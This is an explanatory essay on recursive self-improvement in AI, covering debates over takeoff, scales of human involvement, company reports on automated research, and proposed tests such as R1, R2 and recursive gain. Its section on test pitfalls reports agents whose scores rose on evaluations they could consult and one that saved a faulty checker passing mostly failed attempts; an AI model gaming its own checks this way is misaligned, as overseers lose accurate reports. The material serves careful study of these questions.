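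Many more cases count as RSI under the broad view. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that some people see AI's present role in research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using tools in a process that people still drive. The two groups can agree on every detail of how a researcher works and still disagree about this. It is more useful to ask, as the newsletter Turing Post suggests, whether the gains make the next round of research more effective.

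### Takeoff without a program that rewrites itself

In 2022, Christiano discussed the importance of RSI with Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's views. Soares had argued that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed humans, not that people should expect a "seed AI", meaning an AI built to modify itself.

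Christiano's account starts from the fact that people already work on improving AI. If AI becomes about as good as people at most kinds of work, he expected it to overtake them at AI research at about the same time as it does elsewhere. He guessed that it would first overtake them on 15 to 60 per cent of other tasks, a range he admitted was made up. Within AI research, it would take over some parts while people still added value in others. He expected research to accelerate over years rather than decades. The improvements would be much like those human researchers make, and other companies could also use them.

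This argument does not require a program to edit its own code. A laboratory can use a better model to help develop the next one, whether the old model rewrote itself or helped to train a replacement. The argument is therefore a convincing reply to the claim that takeoff requires self-rewriting programs. Like Good's argument, though, it does not show whether the gains will outpace the growing difficulty of research.

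Christiano contrasted this with the sharp threshold in Yudkowsky's nuclear chain reaction analogy. He thought research would show increasing returns well before takeoff, so people could forecast the speed of takeoff from the observed pace of AI progress.

Soares agreed that his case did not depend on RSI. His best guess was that some self-modification would play a part, but he thought it would be easier to start in a "clean mind" than in a huge, opaque model. He still expected sudden jumps, for other reasons. He thought that AI, without rewriting itself, might cross a threshold like the one that let humans pull far ahead of chimpanzees. The two men therefore disagreed much more about how smooth progress would be than about whether a program had to modify itself.

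Christiano also expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. People can now begin to check this forecast. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. But that estimate covers only one company, and Christiano's forecast was about the pace of AI research in general.

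The difference between a program and an organisation still matters for anyone who wants to monitor or slow the process. A program that rewrote itself on one computer might leave few signs. A laboratory that trains a series of models is easier to monitor because it needs electricity, staff and chips, and a government can count the chips.

### Salvaggio's objection to the word "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) thinks that talk of self-improvement hides where the improvement comes from. He asks what the "self" is, pointing out that today's AI agents run as many instances of the same trained model. He argues that recursion needs diverse input, and that without it a closed loop behaves like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, with the sound circulating until it breaks down into noise.

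A loop also needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Salvaggio discusses an observation by Chen and colleagues that every improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can replace human judgement. Code and mathematics offer good signals because a computer can often check the answer, and companies have used these signals to train models that do well at both. But Salvaggio argues that getting better at work with checkable answers does not make a model better at everything else it would need to improve itself, such as noticing that a line of research has failed.

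His main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026. They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents designed experiments, ran them and evaluated the results without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors then graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering, but they used feedback poorly and did not start again when an approach was plainly not working. Salvaggio says they "failed spectacularly" at everything beyond the engineering. The experiment looked closely at only two papers, so it is better evidence of how agents can fail than of how often they do.

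The best reading of "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is the purely structural one in *From AGI to ASI*, which says in a footnote that "recursive auto-improvement" would be an equally good name. In this sense, the process refers back to itself, but no single machine has to do all the improving, and the process can include people, users' data and experiments.

This also weakens the comparison with a microphone. The 100 copies are identical, but every experiment they run adds information that was not in the model's weights. When they test a new training method, the result depends on what happens when the computers run it.

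The part of the objection about judgement still holds. Identical copies may keep proposing similar experiments and overlooking the same mistakes, and new results won't help much if none of the copies recognises what they mean. Salvaggio accepts that engineers might automate variety, so he describes an unsolved problem but doesn't prove that RSI is impossible. The structural answer also has a drawback, because if the self includes the people who choose the problems and judge the results, its improvement is weaker evidence of what AI could do without them.

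### How researchers grade human involvement

Chen and colleagues' three groups, which depend on who checks an improvement, are one way to separate the contributions of people and AI. A preprint from September 2026, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, looks at who decides what to improve and how. Its authors include researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes how their scale progresses:

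- At the first stage, an AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed.
- It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself.
- In later stages, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release.
- At the fifth stage, it keeps refining the methods by which people and machines improve AI.

In the imaginary laboratory, the copies might start by running a training recipe that an engineer wrote. Later they might choose between recipes, and later still notice that they need data on failed training runs and collect it. At the fifth stage, they would improve how they find and test recipes, which would make the next search better.

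The authors also require improvements to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one answer does not qualify. Only the fifth stage explicitly involves getting better at improving, so an AI could make many decisions alone and still use the same methods every time. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own robot system at the first three stages and does not claim the fifth.

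An experiment described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* shows why it matters which part of a system gets better. An AI system called A-Evolve-Training tested training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters, or weights. The model's test scores rose modestly over four rounds, but that makes the next round of research better only if the model takes over some of the research. A-Evolve-Training also used the results of earlier experiments to change how it approached later ones. This is closer to what the fifth stage requires, because the change is in the system doing the research.

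Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He argued that real recursive self-improvement would require a system to enhance its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. This objection is strong against a program that improves in isolation but weaker against an organisation, which can buy hardware and run tests. A fully autonomous system would have to take over that work.

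Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, drew a different conclusion from the same scale. She said there may never be an obvious "last" model that humans built, because the scale describes a gradual handover of responsibility. Policymakers may still need a cut-off, since a rule has to apply to some activities and not others.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit, is looking for a way to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to make that distinction and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines RSI as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to make further improvements.

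On this definition, a model writing a faster training program counts as recursive self-improvement only once the model trained with that program helps make the next improvement. People can still be involved at every step. The institute says that recursive self-improvement is already emerging inside leading AI companies.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, put more weight on who directs the research. Their report, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, proposes a taxonomy of activities that bear on RSI. They report that AI already writes most of the new code at several leading laboratories, but that none of the systems these laboratories have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. A company could therefore automate nearly all its programming and still leave the main decisions to people.

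Sarma and colleagues add that nobody systematically reports how much research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in models come from AI's own ideas. The last would be the most informative, because the share of the work an AI does doesn't show whether the idea was its own. An AI might write 90 per cent of the code for an experiment whose central idea came from a person.

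### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

By Anthropic's published measure, Claude, its family of models, led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Claude "leads" work when it reaches level AL4 on Anthropic's own scale, at which it directs the work under human supervision. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure in September, and *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) still gave 26 per cent in mid-October.

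Anthropic reported these numbers about itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is large enough to suggest that something changed, but it could partly reflect which projects staff chose to give Claude. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of progress, because a quarter of the projects might produce most of the useful discoveries or hardly any.

In *Research acceleration*, a report that Willison discusses on his blog, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks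 that the company's agents completed successfully.

By definition, the intern does not set its own agenda, so it doesn't contradict what Sarma and colleagues found. OpenAI expects to go further. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks future systems could increasingly "drive their own development".

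Neither company's measure corresponds exactly to a stage on the five-stage scale. Leading a project probably involves choosing how to make an improvement, which would put Claude above the first stage for that work. But an AI can use the same research methods in every project it leads, so even a share of 100 per cent would not show that it had reached the fifth stage.

METR, an outside organisation, had access to Anthropic's data and staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular reports that METR found researchers there used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, though it saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which leaves almost three-quarters of the work below the "lead" level. The check was only partly independent, because Anthropic could censor the report and removed most of the evidence that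 METR considered most useful.

Anthropic's data on working hours show how much the agents still depend on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an internal study in which the agents' total working hours overtook those of human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, such as instructions or approval.

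Suppose a session lasts 100 minutes and the agent spends 80 of them waiting. Making the agent twice as fast would save 10 minutes, while halving the wait would save 40. A better model would help such an organisation most if it also needed less supervision.

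## How to test whether an improvement is recursive

In October 2026, several papers proposed ways to test directly whether one round of improvement makes the next one better, which the amount of research that AI does without people doesn't show. The tests don't depend on whether the change was to weights, code or notes.

### Whether the next round changes at all

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots, gives the simplest test. Improvement is recursive if a system's later learning uses some part of the learning process that the system itself revised and kept. A robot that learns from failed grasps has gained a skill, but it may go on learning in the same way. A system passes the test if it rewrites its reward code, the program that scores attempts during training, and then trains its next controller with the new code, because it has changed how it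 learns.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* sets a lower bar. In its notation, each round has the form

A(t+1) = U(A(t); D),

where A(t) is the system after t rounds, U is the update procedure for one round, and D is a list of design settings, such as who proposes changes and which ones to keep. The system must keep its changes and use the revised version both for its tasks and for further changes to itself. But U and D can stay the same throughout, so a system could qualify without getting any better at improving itself.

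A change can pass even the stricter test and make later rounds worse. Suppose the 100 copies in the imaginary laboratory write down a bad rule for choosing experiments and follow it. The rule passes because it alters every later round, even though it makes each one worse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a roadmap that distinguishes changing the improver from making it better at producing improvements. The improver is the part of a system, or the group, that proposes, tests and keeps changes. Recursion is "structural" if later versions merely inherit a revised improver, and "effective" if the revised improver goes on to produce better improvements.

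### Testing the improver with and without what it has learned

Luo and colleagues propose two conditions for effective recursion, which they call R1 and R2. They explain them with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp, and separate three roles:

- The learner is the robot's controller, which gets better or worse at grasping.
- The learning procedure decides which attempts to collect, how to score them and how to turn them into training.
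- The improver revises the learning procedure. It can be a person, a fixed rule or an AI system.

Adding a corrected grasp to the training data improves the learner. A better rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct improves the learning procedure. Neither change shows that the improver has become better at devising such rules.

R1 concerns what the improver has learned from its earlier repairs. In slightly simplified notation, it requires

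J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F)).

To pass the test, an improver must write procedures that train learners better when it has the knowledge gained from its earlier repairs than when it doesn't. I₀ is the improver with the knowledge it had before those repairs, and I₁ is the same improver with the knowledge it gained from them. Each writes a learning procedure in response to F, a set of new failures, and J is how well a learner performs after training with that procedure. The learners must start out identical and train on the same budget.

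The right-hand side is the frozen-knowledge control, a comparison run in which the improver keeps its design but not the knowledge it gained in earlier rounds. The model, tools and budget stay the same. If the improver's better results came only from more computing power or more human help, the control would do just as well with the same resources.

R2 applies the same comparison to a revision of the improver itself. I₁ studies a new set of past repairs and writes an improved version of itself, I₂, using everything it has learned. It also writes a control version, C, from the same starting point but without access to its acquired knowledge. R2 requires

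J(I₂(F)) > J(I₁(F)) and J(I₂(F)) > J(C(F)).

The successor must beat both its parent and a control, which is the version the parent wrote without using its acquired knowledge. The first comparison rules out a revision that changes nothing or does harm. The second shows whether the acquired knowledge helped, since an improver might also produce a better version of itself just by trying again.

These conditions do not depend on whether a system changes its own machinery, which was the subject of the older dispute. Shared notes could meet R1, although Yudkowsky would class them as mere knowledge. R2 is closer to his requirement because the improver must revise itself, but the revision could be to its stored guidance or its code. Both conditions allow people to set the goals and run the experiments, as long as the useful part of the revision comes from what the system learned rather than from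 a designer getting better at designing.

A related comparison, the fixed-improver control, keeps the original improver while the rest of the system changes. If a system that revises its improver does better than this control, the revisions contributed to the gain. But the comparison doesn't show which acquired knowledge led to the revisions, so it is weaker evidence for R2.

Freezing the right thing can be difficult. An engineer can remove a file of notes and leave the rest of an agent alone, but can't easily remove from a neural network's weights what it learned last month. Comparing the network with an earlier saved copy is enough for R1 but not for R2, because the earlier copy is a different parent. The imaginary laboratory could therefore apply R2 much more easily to its shared notes (c) than to copies that retrain on their own output (a). Luo and colleagues say that cases like (a) need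 a test of their own.

Running the test on robots also takes a lot of work. I₀, I₁, I₂ and C must each write a learning procedure, and each procedure needs a learner trained on real hardware. At 300 practice attempts per learner, the number used in an existing robot study, a single run takes about 1,200 attempts, not counting evaluation or repeats. Luo and colleagues found no physical system that had passed a controlled test of either condition, but they did find fixed-improver comparisons among software agents, where trying out a change takes much less work.

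### Recursive gain as a saving in work

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, measures improvement by how much work a system needs to do a task. A system has a better "grasp" of a task if it can reach the same result with less work. A system with poor grasp can make up for it by doing a lot of work, which Sunehag calls "grind". Sunehag applies this measure to the task of producing a better AI system.

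A system shows "positive recursive gain" if it helps to produce a successor, and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work. In simplified notation,

w(r₁, q) < w(r₀, q),

where r₀ is the original system, r₁ is its successor, and w is the least work that each needs to make an improvement of size q. The successor can also qualify by making a larger improvement with the same work and information. The original system must have made a real contribution, so that changing some part of it would have changed how the successor came about.

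The word "comparable" matters because a fixed target gets closer as systems improve. If the target is a score of 90, a system that scores 50 needs 40 more points, but a successor that scores 80 needs only 10. The successor may reach 90 with less work even if it is no better at making improvements. Sunehag therefore measures each improvement relative to the system that makes it.

Recursive self-improvement requires a sequence of such gains. Each successor must improve on its producer in this way, with the same evaluator, the same method of counting work and the same decision about what belongs to the system. The number of steps needed for an improvement of fixed size can't keep falling for ever. If it starts at 1,000 and each successor saves at least one step, it can fall at most 999 times, because every improvement takes at least one step. After that, the systems must make larger improvements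 or receive different information.

Sunehag proves that a very simple program can show positive recursive gain for several rounds. The program looks for binary words in an unsorted catalogue. To find 0110, it separates the words that begin with 0 from those that begin with 1, then divides the first group by the second digit, and so on. It keeps every group it makes, so when it later looks for 0010, it can start from the words beginning with 00 instead of searching the whole catalogue. Each round makes more words quick to find and takes less work than the round before. If someone undoes the first division made in a round, the next round loses its saving, which shows that the saving comes from the earlier work.

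The program only rearranges a catalogue it already has, without gaining new information about the world, yet it becomes more efficient at improving the catalogue further. Reorganising knowledge can therefore be recursive in Sunehag's sense. But calling an improvement recursive implies little about takeoff, since this program qualifies and can never do more than sort the catalogue.

The result can depend on whether one counts human work or machine work. Suppose an improvement takes 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), and the next comparable improvement takes 60 hours of researchers' time and 3,000 GPU-hours. The laboratory now uses researchers' time more efficiently but chips less efficiently. If researchers' time was what limited its progress, the second improvement may still arrive sooner than the first did. Sunehag therefore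 counts human and machine work separately.

Progress can also speed up without any recursive gain. If each new model takes twice as much work as the last but three times as many people and machines are working on it, models will arrive faster even though each successor is worse at making the next. Forecasting the pace of AI development therefore requires knowing about both efficiency and resources.

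### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an improver trains small models and at first raises their test scores by 4 points per 100 GPU-hours. It keeps notes on which training changes helped and why. On new problems, it adds 6 points per 100 GPU-hours with its notes and 4 when the experimenters withhold them.

The notes are now part of how the improver trains models, so it passes the simplest test. It also meets R1, provided the problems were new to it and the models and budgets matched. Without the notes, it returns to its old rate, which suggests that they account for the whole gain. If it had also added 6 points without them, something else, such as easier problems, would most likely have explained the gain.

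The improver also shows positive recursive gain for one round, because it achieves more with the same resources. If points come at a steady rate, it now needs about 67 GPU-hours for a 4-point improvement that used to take 100. The gain counts as recursive only if the improver produced the notes itself, because notes written by an engineer are outside help, however useful.

R2 is still untested because the improver has not yet revised itself. To test it, the experimenters could ask the improver to rewrite its own method for choosing experiments, once with the notes and once without them. They would then compare both new versions with the parent, which adds 6 points.

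| Points added by the version written with the notes | Points added by the version written without them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | Meets R2 |
| 8 | 8 | Fails, because the notes made no difference to the revision |
| 6 | 5 | Fails, because the successor is no better than its parent |

The numbers also don't show whether the gains would continue. The improver might add 6 points in every later round, in which case the notes gave it a one-off gain. Or it might add 6, then 7, then 7.5, then 7.75, with each increase half the size of the one before. Every successor would then be better at making improvements than its producer, but none would add more than 8 points, twice the original rate. A process can therefore pass all these tests for recursion without leading to a takeoff, which also depends on how large the later gains are.

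### What can go wrong with the tests

An engineer can often tell from a system's code whether a change feeds into the next round, but not whether a model uses the notes it receives. R1, R2 and recursive gain all depend on comparing scores, which is easier to get wrong.

Suppose the improver with notes in the worked example had used 150 GPU-hours and the control only 100. At the old rate of 4 points per 100 hours, the improver would have added 6 points even if the notes were useless. Computing power is only one part of the budget. Luo and colleagues describe an evaluation of the model GPT-6 Astra on a set of simulated robot tasks, where the usual limits allowed between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing. An improver could stay within a limit on movement and do better only by thinking for longer.

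The experimenters should also report how much compute it took to produce the notes. With the notes, the improver gains 6 points in 100 GPU-hours instead of 150. If writing the notes took 300 GPU-hours, it would take six such rounds to save that much compute, assuming the notes stayed useful for that long. Sunehag's test has a similar weakness, since a successor can look efficient when somebody outside the system has done part of the work.

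Leaked test items are a particular problem for the frozen-knowledge control. If the notes contain answers to the test, the improver will do well with them and badly without them, just as it would if they contained real insight into training. The new problems must therefore be ones that played no part in the improver's earlier work. Repeated use can also spoil a test, even when nobody sees the answers, because experimenters who keep choosing the version with the best score will eventually choose versions that suit that test. Luo and colleagues describe coding agents that improved on evaluations they could consult but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when the experimenters introduced hidden changes to the simulation.

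A faulty judge can do similar damage. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that language models acting as judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own work. Using the same judge for both sides of a comparison doesn't solve this, because the improver's notes may record which kinds of answer the judge favours. In a simulated robot experiment that Luo and colleagues cite, an agent saved a program to check whether its attempts had succeeded. Of the 699 later attempts that the program passed, 91 per cent had actually failed. That run ended with a true success rate of 4.6 per cent, against 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two similar runs without the faulty checker. A judge outside the improver's control could have exposed the error.

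A test needs enough runs to distinguish a gain from luck and enough rounds to show whether gains continue. R1 needs only one comparison and R2 only two rounds, so neither shows that gains continue over many rounds. But running many rounds is not evidence of recursion either. In one simulated study, an agent spent 123 rounds discovering new skills. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never succeeded at the task they were meant for.

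*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports a proposal that would address several of these problems together. Experimenters would give earlier and later improvers the same starting points and the same budget, keep the test tasks sealed, repeat the runs and include a control in which the improver stays fixed. They would still need a judge that doesn't share the system's errors, which may be the hardest requirement to meet in fields where a computer can't check the answer.

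### How far existing loops are closed, and where they work

Of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 393 cover improvement during use, 340 cover training on self-generated data or feedback, 318 cover better ways of judging results, 139 cover automated research, and the other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. People still audit the outcome in nearly all the work, and fully closed loops are rare in every category. Chen and colleagues think the most consequential kind is a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with no human review.

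Improvement loops work best when the feedback signal is reliable. Chen and colleagues rank the signals from formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that the demonstrated improvement weakens in the same order. Training on self-generated data works in code and mathematics but gets worse where a computer can't check the answers. Without a good check, a loop may confirm its mistakes or produce less and less varied output.

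In a study of literary translation covered by the survey, nine language models revised their own translations in seven language pairs without such a check. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, but they improved faithfulness to the original much less consistently. An earlier study found that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Newer systems therefore tend to use an outside check. Chen and colleagues describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

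These findings don't show how many systems would meet R1 or R2, because the survey classifies papers by what improves and who checks it. The survey does mention "scientific amnesia", a failure that R1 should detect. In this failure, an AI's results improve from one research campaign to the next, but it accumulates no knowledge of how to do research.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that no study has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Their survey has not been peer reviewed.

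Both surveys describe a very young field. About three-quarters of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected appeared in 2026. One person classified them, with the help of automatic rules. Their survey also relies on what AI companies choose to publish, so it could easily miss the most fully closed loops, which are likely to be inside the leading laboratories.

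## When one model reorganises what it already knows

Sunehag's word-finding program became more efficient just by rearranging its own catalogue. A language model might do something similar on a far larger scale, because its weights hold a lot of knowledge that it uses slowly or unreliably. Reorganising knowledge means changing where it is stored, how fast it can be used or which system holds it, without taking in new observations. In the imaginary laboratory, the 100 copies would be reorganising knowledge if they retrained on their own output, change (a), without anyone running an experiment or giving them new text.

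### Knowing something without having worked it out

In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed describing a computer system by its goals and knowledge, without looking at how its program works. An observer assumes the system is rational, meaning it takes an action if it knows the action will achieve one of its goals. The system's knowledge is whatever the observer must attribute to it to predict its actions.

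A perfectly rational system would also know everything that follows logically from the facts it knows. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) uses chess to show how strong this assumption is. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited time and memory would know how to play perfectly as soon as they learned the rules, whereas real beginners know the rules and still play badly.

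Dietterich uses Newell's idea to distinguish two kinds of learning. In symbol-level learning, a system performs better although its knowledge, in Newell's sense, stays the same. In knowledge-level learning, it gains knowledge that it could not have inferred before, however long it ran.

His example of symbol-level learning is LEX, a program that solves integration problems from calculus. LEX starts with the standard operations of integration and tries them one after another, so with enough time it can solve any problem that those operations can solve. With practice it learns which operations to try on which expressions, which makes it faster but doesn't add to the problems it can solve. By contrast, a program called AQ11 used 290 examples of diseased soybean plants to produce rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. The rules did not follow logically from the examples, so AQ11 had learned at the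 knowledge level.

Dietterich admits that the distinction gives an odd result for chess. It implies that a grandmaster who has studied for years knows no more than a beginner, because everything the grandmaster has learned follows from the rules. Dietterich finds this "very unsatisfying" and suggests treating the grandmaster as two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search every possible game. The other is a growing store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and it does gain knowledge. Whether a system has learned something new therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, as does whether a change counts as the system's own improvement.

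A program can gain beliefs with no outside input. Dietterich imagines one that generates random strings, discards any that don't form a logical sentence, and adds the rest to its beliefs if they are consistent with those it already holds. Its knowledge grows by his definition, but the new beliefs need not be true. If the program has no belief about whether one training method is better than another, it will accept whichever answer it generates first.

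AM, a real program by Lenat, also took no input. It used rules of thumb to alter and combine mathematical concepts, and built up a large collection of them. Mathematics suits this approach because a mathematician can check a result without observing the world.

### When learned rules cost more than they save

Symbol-level learning can also make a system slower. In the 1980s, Steven Minton studied this problem in PRODIGY, a program that planned sequences of actions, such as stacking blocks in a given order. PRODIGY learned by explaining its own choices. If a choice led to a dead end, it worked out why and turned the explanation into a general rule for avoiding similar choices.

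Each rule takes time to use, because the program has to check whether it applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated the condition that a useful rule must meet, which is that the total benefit of applying it must outweigh the total cost of checking it. Suppose a rule saves s seconds when it applies, applies on a share p of the occasions when the program checks it, and takes c seconds to check. The average gain is then

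ps − c.

A rule that saved 10 seconds but applied only one time in 20 would save half a second on average. If checking whether it applied took a second each time, the program would be faster without it, even though the rule is correct. Researchers call this the utility problem. An agent that searches a long file of saved notes before every step faces the same trade-off.

*Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) describes how PRODIGY weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the rules it learned. According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's later book, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of them. With these rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast in block stacking, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. This was close to the speed-up from hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules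 came from failures rather than successes.

Zito-Wolf had expected the benefit to grow with the size of the problem. If a rule removes some of the options at every choice, the saving should multiply as the number of choices rises. He found a consistent speed-up in Minton's results, but no clear sign that it grew with problem size.

The value of a rule also depends on the rest of the program. *COMPOSER*, another paper on the utility problem, defines the value of a change as the difference it makes to a particular planner. If PRODIGY already has a rule that excludes a bad choice, a second rule excluding the same choice only adds checking time. A system that keeps reorganising the same knowledge may therefore gain less from each new rule.

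PRODIGY also can't learn anything that its existing knowledge does not already imply, as Zito-Wolf notes, and better rules can't remove this limitation.

### The objection from information theory

A result called the data processing inequality seems to apply the same limit to every system. Let W be something one wants to know about the world, X the data one has, and Y anything one computes from the data. The inequality states that

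I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I(X; W), the mutual information, measures how much X reveals about W. It holds for any way of processing the data, including methods that use random numbers, as long as the processing brings in no further evidence about W.

Suppose W is whether a new drug works, and X is the records of a trial with 20 patients. However well a statistician analyses the records, the analysis can't contain more evidence about the drug than the records do. Similarly, the 100 copies could write a million pages about an untested training method and retrain on them, but they would have no more evidence about whether it works than when they started. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the inequality appears to make synthetic data (training data generated by models) worthless.

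In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses a related argument against Bostrom, who had warned that an AI might improve itself quickly enough to dominate the world. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the AI's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise too. Suppose effort is always twice the AI's intelligence, measured in some unit, and recalcitrance always equals its intelligence. The AI then gains two units a year however intelligent it becomes, so its growth is steady rather than exponential.

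Benthall explores how recalcitrance might behave by looking at prediction, which almost any intelligent system needs. He models the AI as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data come in. Such an agent could improve in four ways.

| What the agent could improve | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | No calculation can be better than exact |
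| Speed of its calculations | The hardware it runs on |
| Its prior probabilities | It has no intelligent way to change them without data |
| Its data | No fixed limit, but it must interact with the world to get more |

Benthall concludes that changes to an AI's algorithms alone won't cause an intelligence explosion, and that policymakers should worry more about access to data. He says his argument is not decisive.

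The limits on accuracy and speed matter only to a system that is close to them. Dietterich's ideal chess player calculates exactly and instantly, so it would beat every human player knowing only the rules. Benthall doesn't estimate how far actual AI systems are from these limits. The limit on data is more serious for an AI that can't run experiments, though a laboratory can run them.

### Why computation can produce something new

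The main reply to the objection from information theory is that the inequality doesn't account for the time it takes to work something out. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but most people would need several minutes. Telling them that the answer is 89 and 97 saves them that work, even though someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it.

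Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes this into account. Imagine sending someone a set of data in as few bits as possible. One could send a program that predicts the data, followed by corrections for whatever the program fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

(length of P) + (expected length of the corrections).

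The length of the chosen program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures how much structure someone with that much computing time can find. The length of the corrections, called time-bounded entropy, measures how random the data still look. A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict the tosses better than guessing. The sequence 010101... has little of either, because a very short program predicts all of it.

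On this account, computation can create information for an observer with limited time. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program published in 2018. It started with only the rules and an algorithm for learning by playing against itself, and no human games. The rules and the algorithm can both be described briefly, but after thousands of hours of computing the program held megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy, and played better than any human. An observer with unlimited computing power could have worked all of this out from the rules, but nobody has that much, so the trained program was far more useful to people than a description of how to train it.

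More computation does not always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting one.

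| Rule | Behaviour | How random the results look | Structure a model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The models quickly learned all they could about rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving as they trained for longer. The three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, so the difference came from what each rule produced.

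Even reordering existing data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games recorded in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the moves after it. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is much harder. The models given the position first predicted the data less well but learned more structure, possibly because they had to understand the board better. With little computing power, the difference disappeared.

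These experiments support the claim that a model can gain from reorganising data, but they don't show that the gain will be useful. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure will help with a particular task. The data processing inequality also still holds. AlphaZero could learn so much without observing anything because the answer to every question about chess follows from the rules, but whether a drug works can't be worked out from the records of 20 patients.

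Many research questions fall between these cases. Suppose one paper reports that a certain kind of noise limits how well models train, and another, in a field that the first paper's readers don't follow, describes a way to remove it. A model that learned from both papers might be the first to connect them. The idea would be new, although it contains no new observation. But it would still be a guess, and the model would need an experiment to test it. If each finding independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding in the new setting, the combined idea has only a 64 per cent chance of working.

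### Sharpening

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Sharpening is training a model on its own best answers so that it gives them more often:

1. The model answers each problem in a set many times.
2. A checker, or the model itself, selects the best answers.
3. Training changes the weights to make answers like these more likely.
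4. The model answers more problems with its new weights, and the process repeats.

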